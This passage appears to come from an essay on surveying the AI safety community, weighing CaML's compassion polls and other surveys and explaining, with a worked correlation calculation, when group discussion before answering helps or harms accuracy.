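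CaML found the strongest agreement on a question that only the forum answered, which was whether compassion should be included if developers go on training AI systems to be helpful, harmless and honest. Of those who answered, 89% leaned towards yes. Few people would object to adding compassion to a list of virtues, and the respondents had chosen to take part in a poll by an organisation with "compassion" in its name. The result also doesn't show how much they would give up for compassion.

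To CaML's credit, the panel answered before the forum did, and the report shows the spread of votes as well as the averages. CaML also told voters that it was "not trying to find the 'right' answers", so it is fairest to judge the polls as a way to start a discussion, and they drew more than 100 comments. One voter changed an answer "quite a lot" after CaML explained what a question meant, much like the participant with 60 starfish.

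### When discussion is worth the lost independence

People who discuss a question before answering it can catch misunderstandings and share evidence that only one of them had. A community may also need its results soon. AI Impacts published ESPAI's latest wave about 21 months after running it, and by then AI systems could do far more than when the researchers answered. A faster, less careful survey might have been more useful to someone deciding what to fund in 2025.

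Early results can also correct false beliefs about the community, such as those AE Studio found. Until someone publishes the figures, a member may stay quiet because they wrongly think no one else shares their view.

The more similar discussion makes people's mistakes, the more their individual errors must shrink to keep the group's average as accurate. Suppose the errors of 59 people, the number who answered at the Summit on Existential Security, have a correlation of 0.1. If discussion raises that to 0.5, their average will become less accurate unless each person's typical error falls by more than half. In Becker's experiment, individual error fell by 23%, which would offset a rise in correlation from 0.1 to only about 0.18.

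An organiser can avoid most of this loss by first collecting private answers, which takes a few minutes per person. The community can then argue freely, and the organiser will still have the original answers if the discussion goes badly. CaML could have done this on the forum by opening comments after voting closed, provided it had tested the wording beforehand.

If there is no time for two rounds, open discussion makes most sense when people hold different pieces of evidence and give reasons along with their numbers. It also helps if the question will resolve soon, so the group can find out whether talking made it more accurate. A safety team deciding this week whether to release a model should probably talk first, since its members may have run different tests and a misunderstanding could do serious harm. An annual survey of extinction risk has much less reason to start with discussion,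 because most respondents have read the same public arguments, nobody can check the answer, and the organisers will want to compare this year's figures with next year's.
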